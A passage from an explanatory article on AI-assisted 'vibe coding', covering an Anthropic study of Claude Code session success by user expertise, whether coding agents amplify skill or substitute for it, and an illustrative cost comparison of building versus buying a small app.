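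The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and judged whether the user had succeeded. "Verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit approval.

In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Success rates rose in both groups over the seven months, but the five-point gap didn't change. On a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. However, a scientist or financial analyst may know how to program, so someone's job is only a rough guide to programming skill.

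Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. The model rated each user's expertise in the job at hand, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing any Python. Novices' sessions had verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, and other users 5% to 7%.

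Part of this gap may come from the method. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert. Beginners may also be less likely to run tests or save commits, which would lower their verified success even when their programs worked. The data end before Fable 5 came out, so they don't reflect what the strongest models of late 2026 have changed.

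### Amplifier or substitute?

Willison calls agents "amplifiers of existing experience". He thinks his conversations with them would be "moon language" to most people. His prompt for the map add-on is a good example. On this view, agents help good programmers work much faster but don't give other people the same abilities.

Paterson, Masnick and the Romanian professor are evidence that a beginner can still get a useful program. This is consistent with Willison's remarks, which explained why he isn't afraid for his career as a software engineer. To build his fasting timer, Paterson had to know how fasts should be recorded, and he knew that better than a hired programmer would have. He had much more trouble with accounts, hosting and sign-ins, which would have been routine for someone with Willison's background.

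Anthropic's figures fit this explanation, since most of the benefit of expertise came from a working knowledge of the task. Many beginners already have that knowledge for a small program of their own, but they are less likely to know about needs that don't show on the screen, such as data protection.

### Building or buying

Scheinfeldt writes that he may never buy an app again. His apps do only what he wants, and when he wants something different, he asks Claude to change them. Yglesias, who gave up vibe coding, wants professional companies to use AI to make their products better and cheaper. Willison sympathizes and says he could learn plumbing from YouTube videos but "would rather hire a plumber".

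The price of the AI is only part of the cost. Suppose someone wants to replace an app that costs $80 a year and expects to use the replacement for three years. The numbers below are invented, except that $20 is the usual price of a basic monthly subscription to Claude or ChatGPT. The homemade app runs on the owner's computer, so it needs no paid hosting.

| Over three years | Buy | Build |
|---|---|---|
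| App subscription | $240 | – |
| AI subscription, one month | – | $20 |
| Tokens for later repairs, $10 a year | – | $30 |
| Time to choose or build | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Upkeep, 2 hours a year | – | 6 hours |
| Total | $240 and 1 hour | $50 and 14 hours |

Building saves $190 but takes 13 more hours, so it pays only if the owner values that time at less than about $15 an hour. If half of all attempts fail after the full eight hours, each working app takes 16 hours to build on average, and the break-even point drops to about $9 an hour. Hosting at $5 a month would cost $180 and use up nearly all the savings. Keeping the AI subscription for all three years would cost $720, three times the price of the commercial app, though someone who already pays for it or uses it to replace several apps can leave out much of that cost.

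The calculation changes if the owner enjoys the work, as Willison evidently does with his games. It is also based on the two apps being equally good, which they often aren't. Scheinfeldt, for example, had found only inferior replacements for his old swimming app. On the other hand, a commercial app may come with support and security updates that the builder would otherwise have to provide.

People who build their own apps still depend partly on software companies. The writer Ian Bogost has made a dozen or more programs for himself, but Scheinfeldt reports that he worries the big platforms still decide what such software is allowed to do. Paterson's timer, for example, is a web app partly because of Apple's rules for iPhone apps.
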